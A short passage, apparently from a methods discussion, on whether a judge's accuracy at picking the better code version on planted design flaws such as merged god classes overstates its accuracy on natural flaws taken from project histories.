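It is an open question whether natural design flaws are also harder to spot than planted ones. One reason to expect so is that a god class made by merging classes still has clear boundaries between the original parts. A tester could add a second set of pairs from project histories, using the code before and after developers fixed a design problem. Those pairs would need the same behaviour checks, and many would differ in more than one way. But if a judge picked the better version in 75% of the planted pairs and only 60% of the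 natural ones, the tester would know not to rely on the 75% figure.
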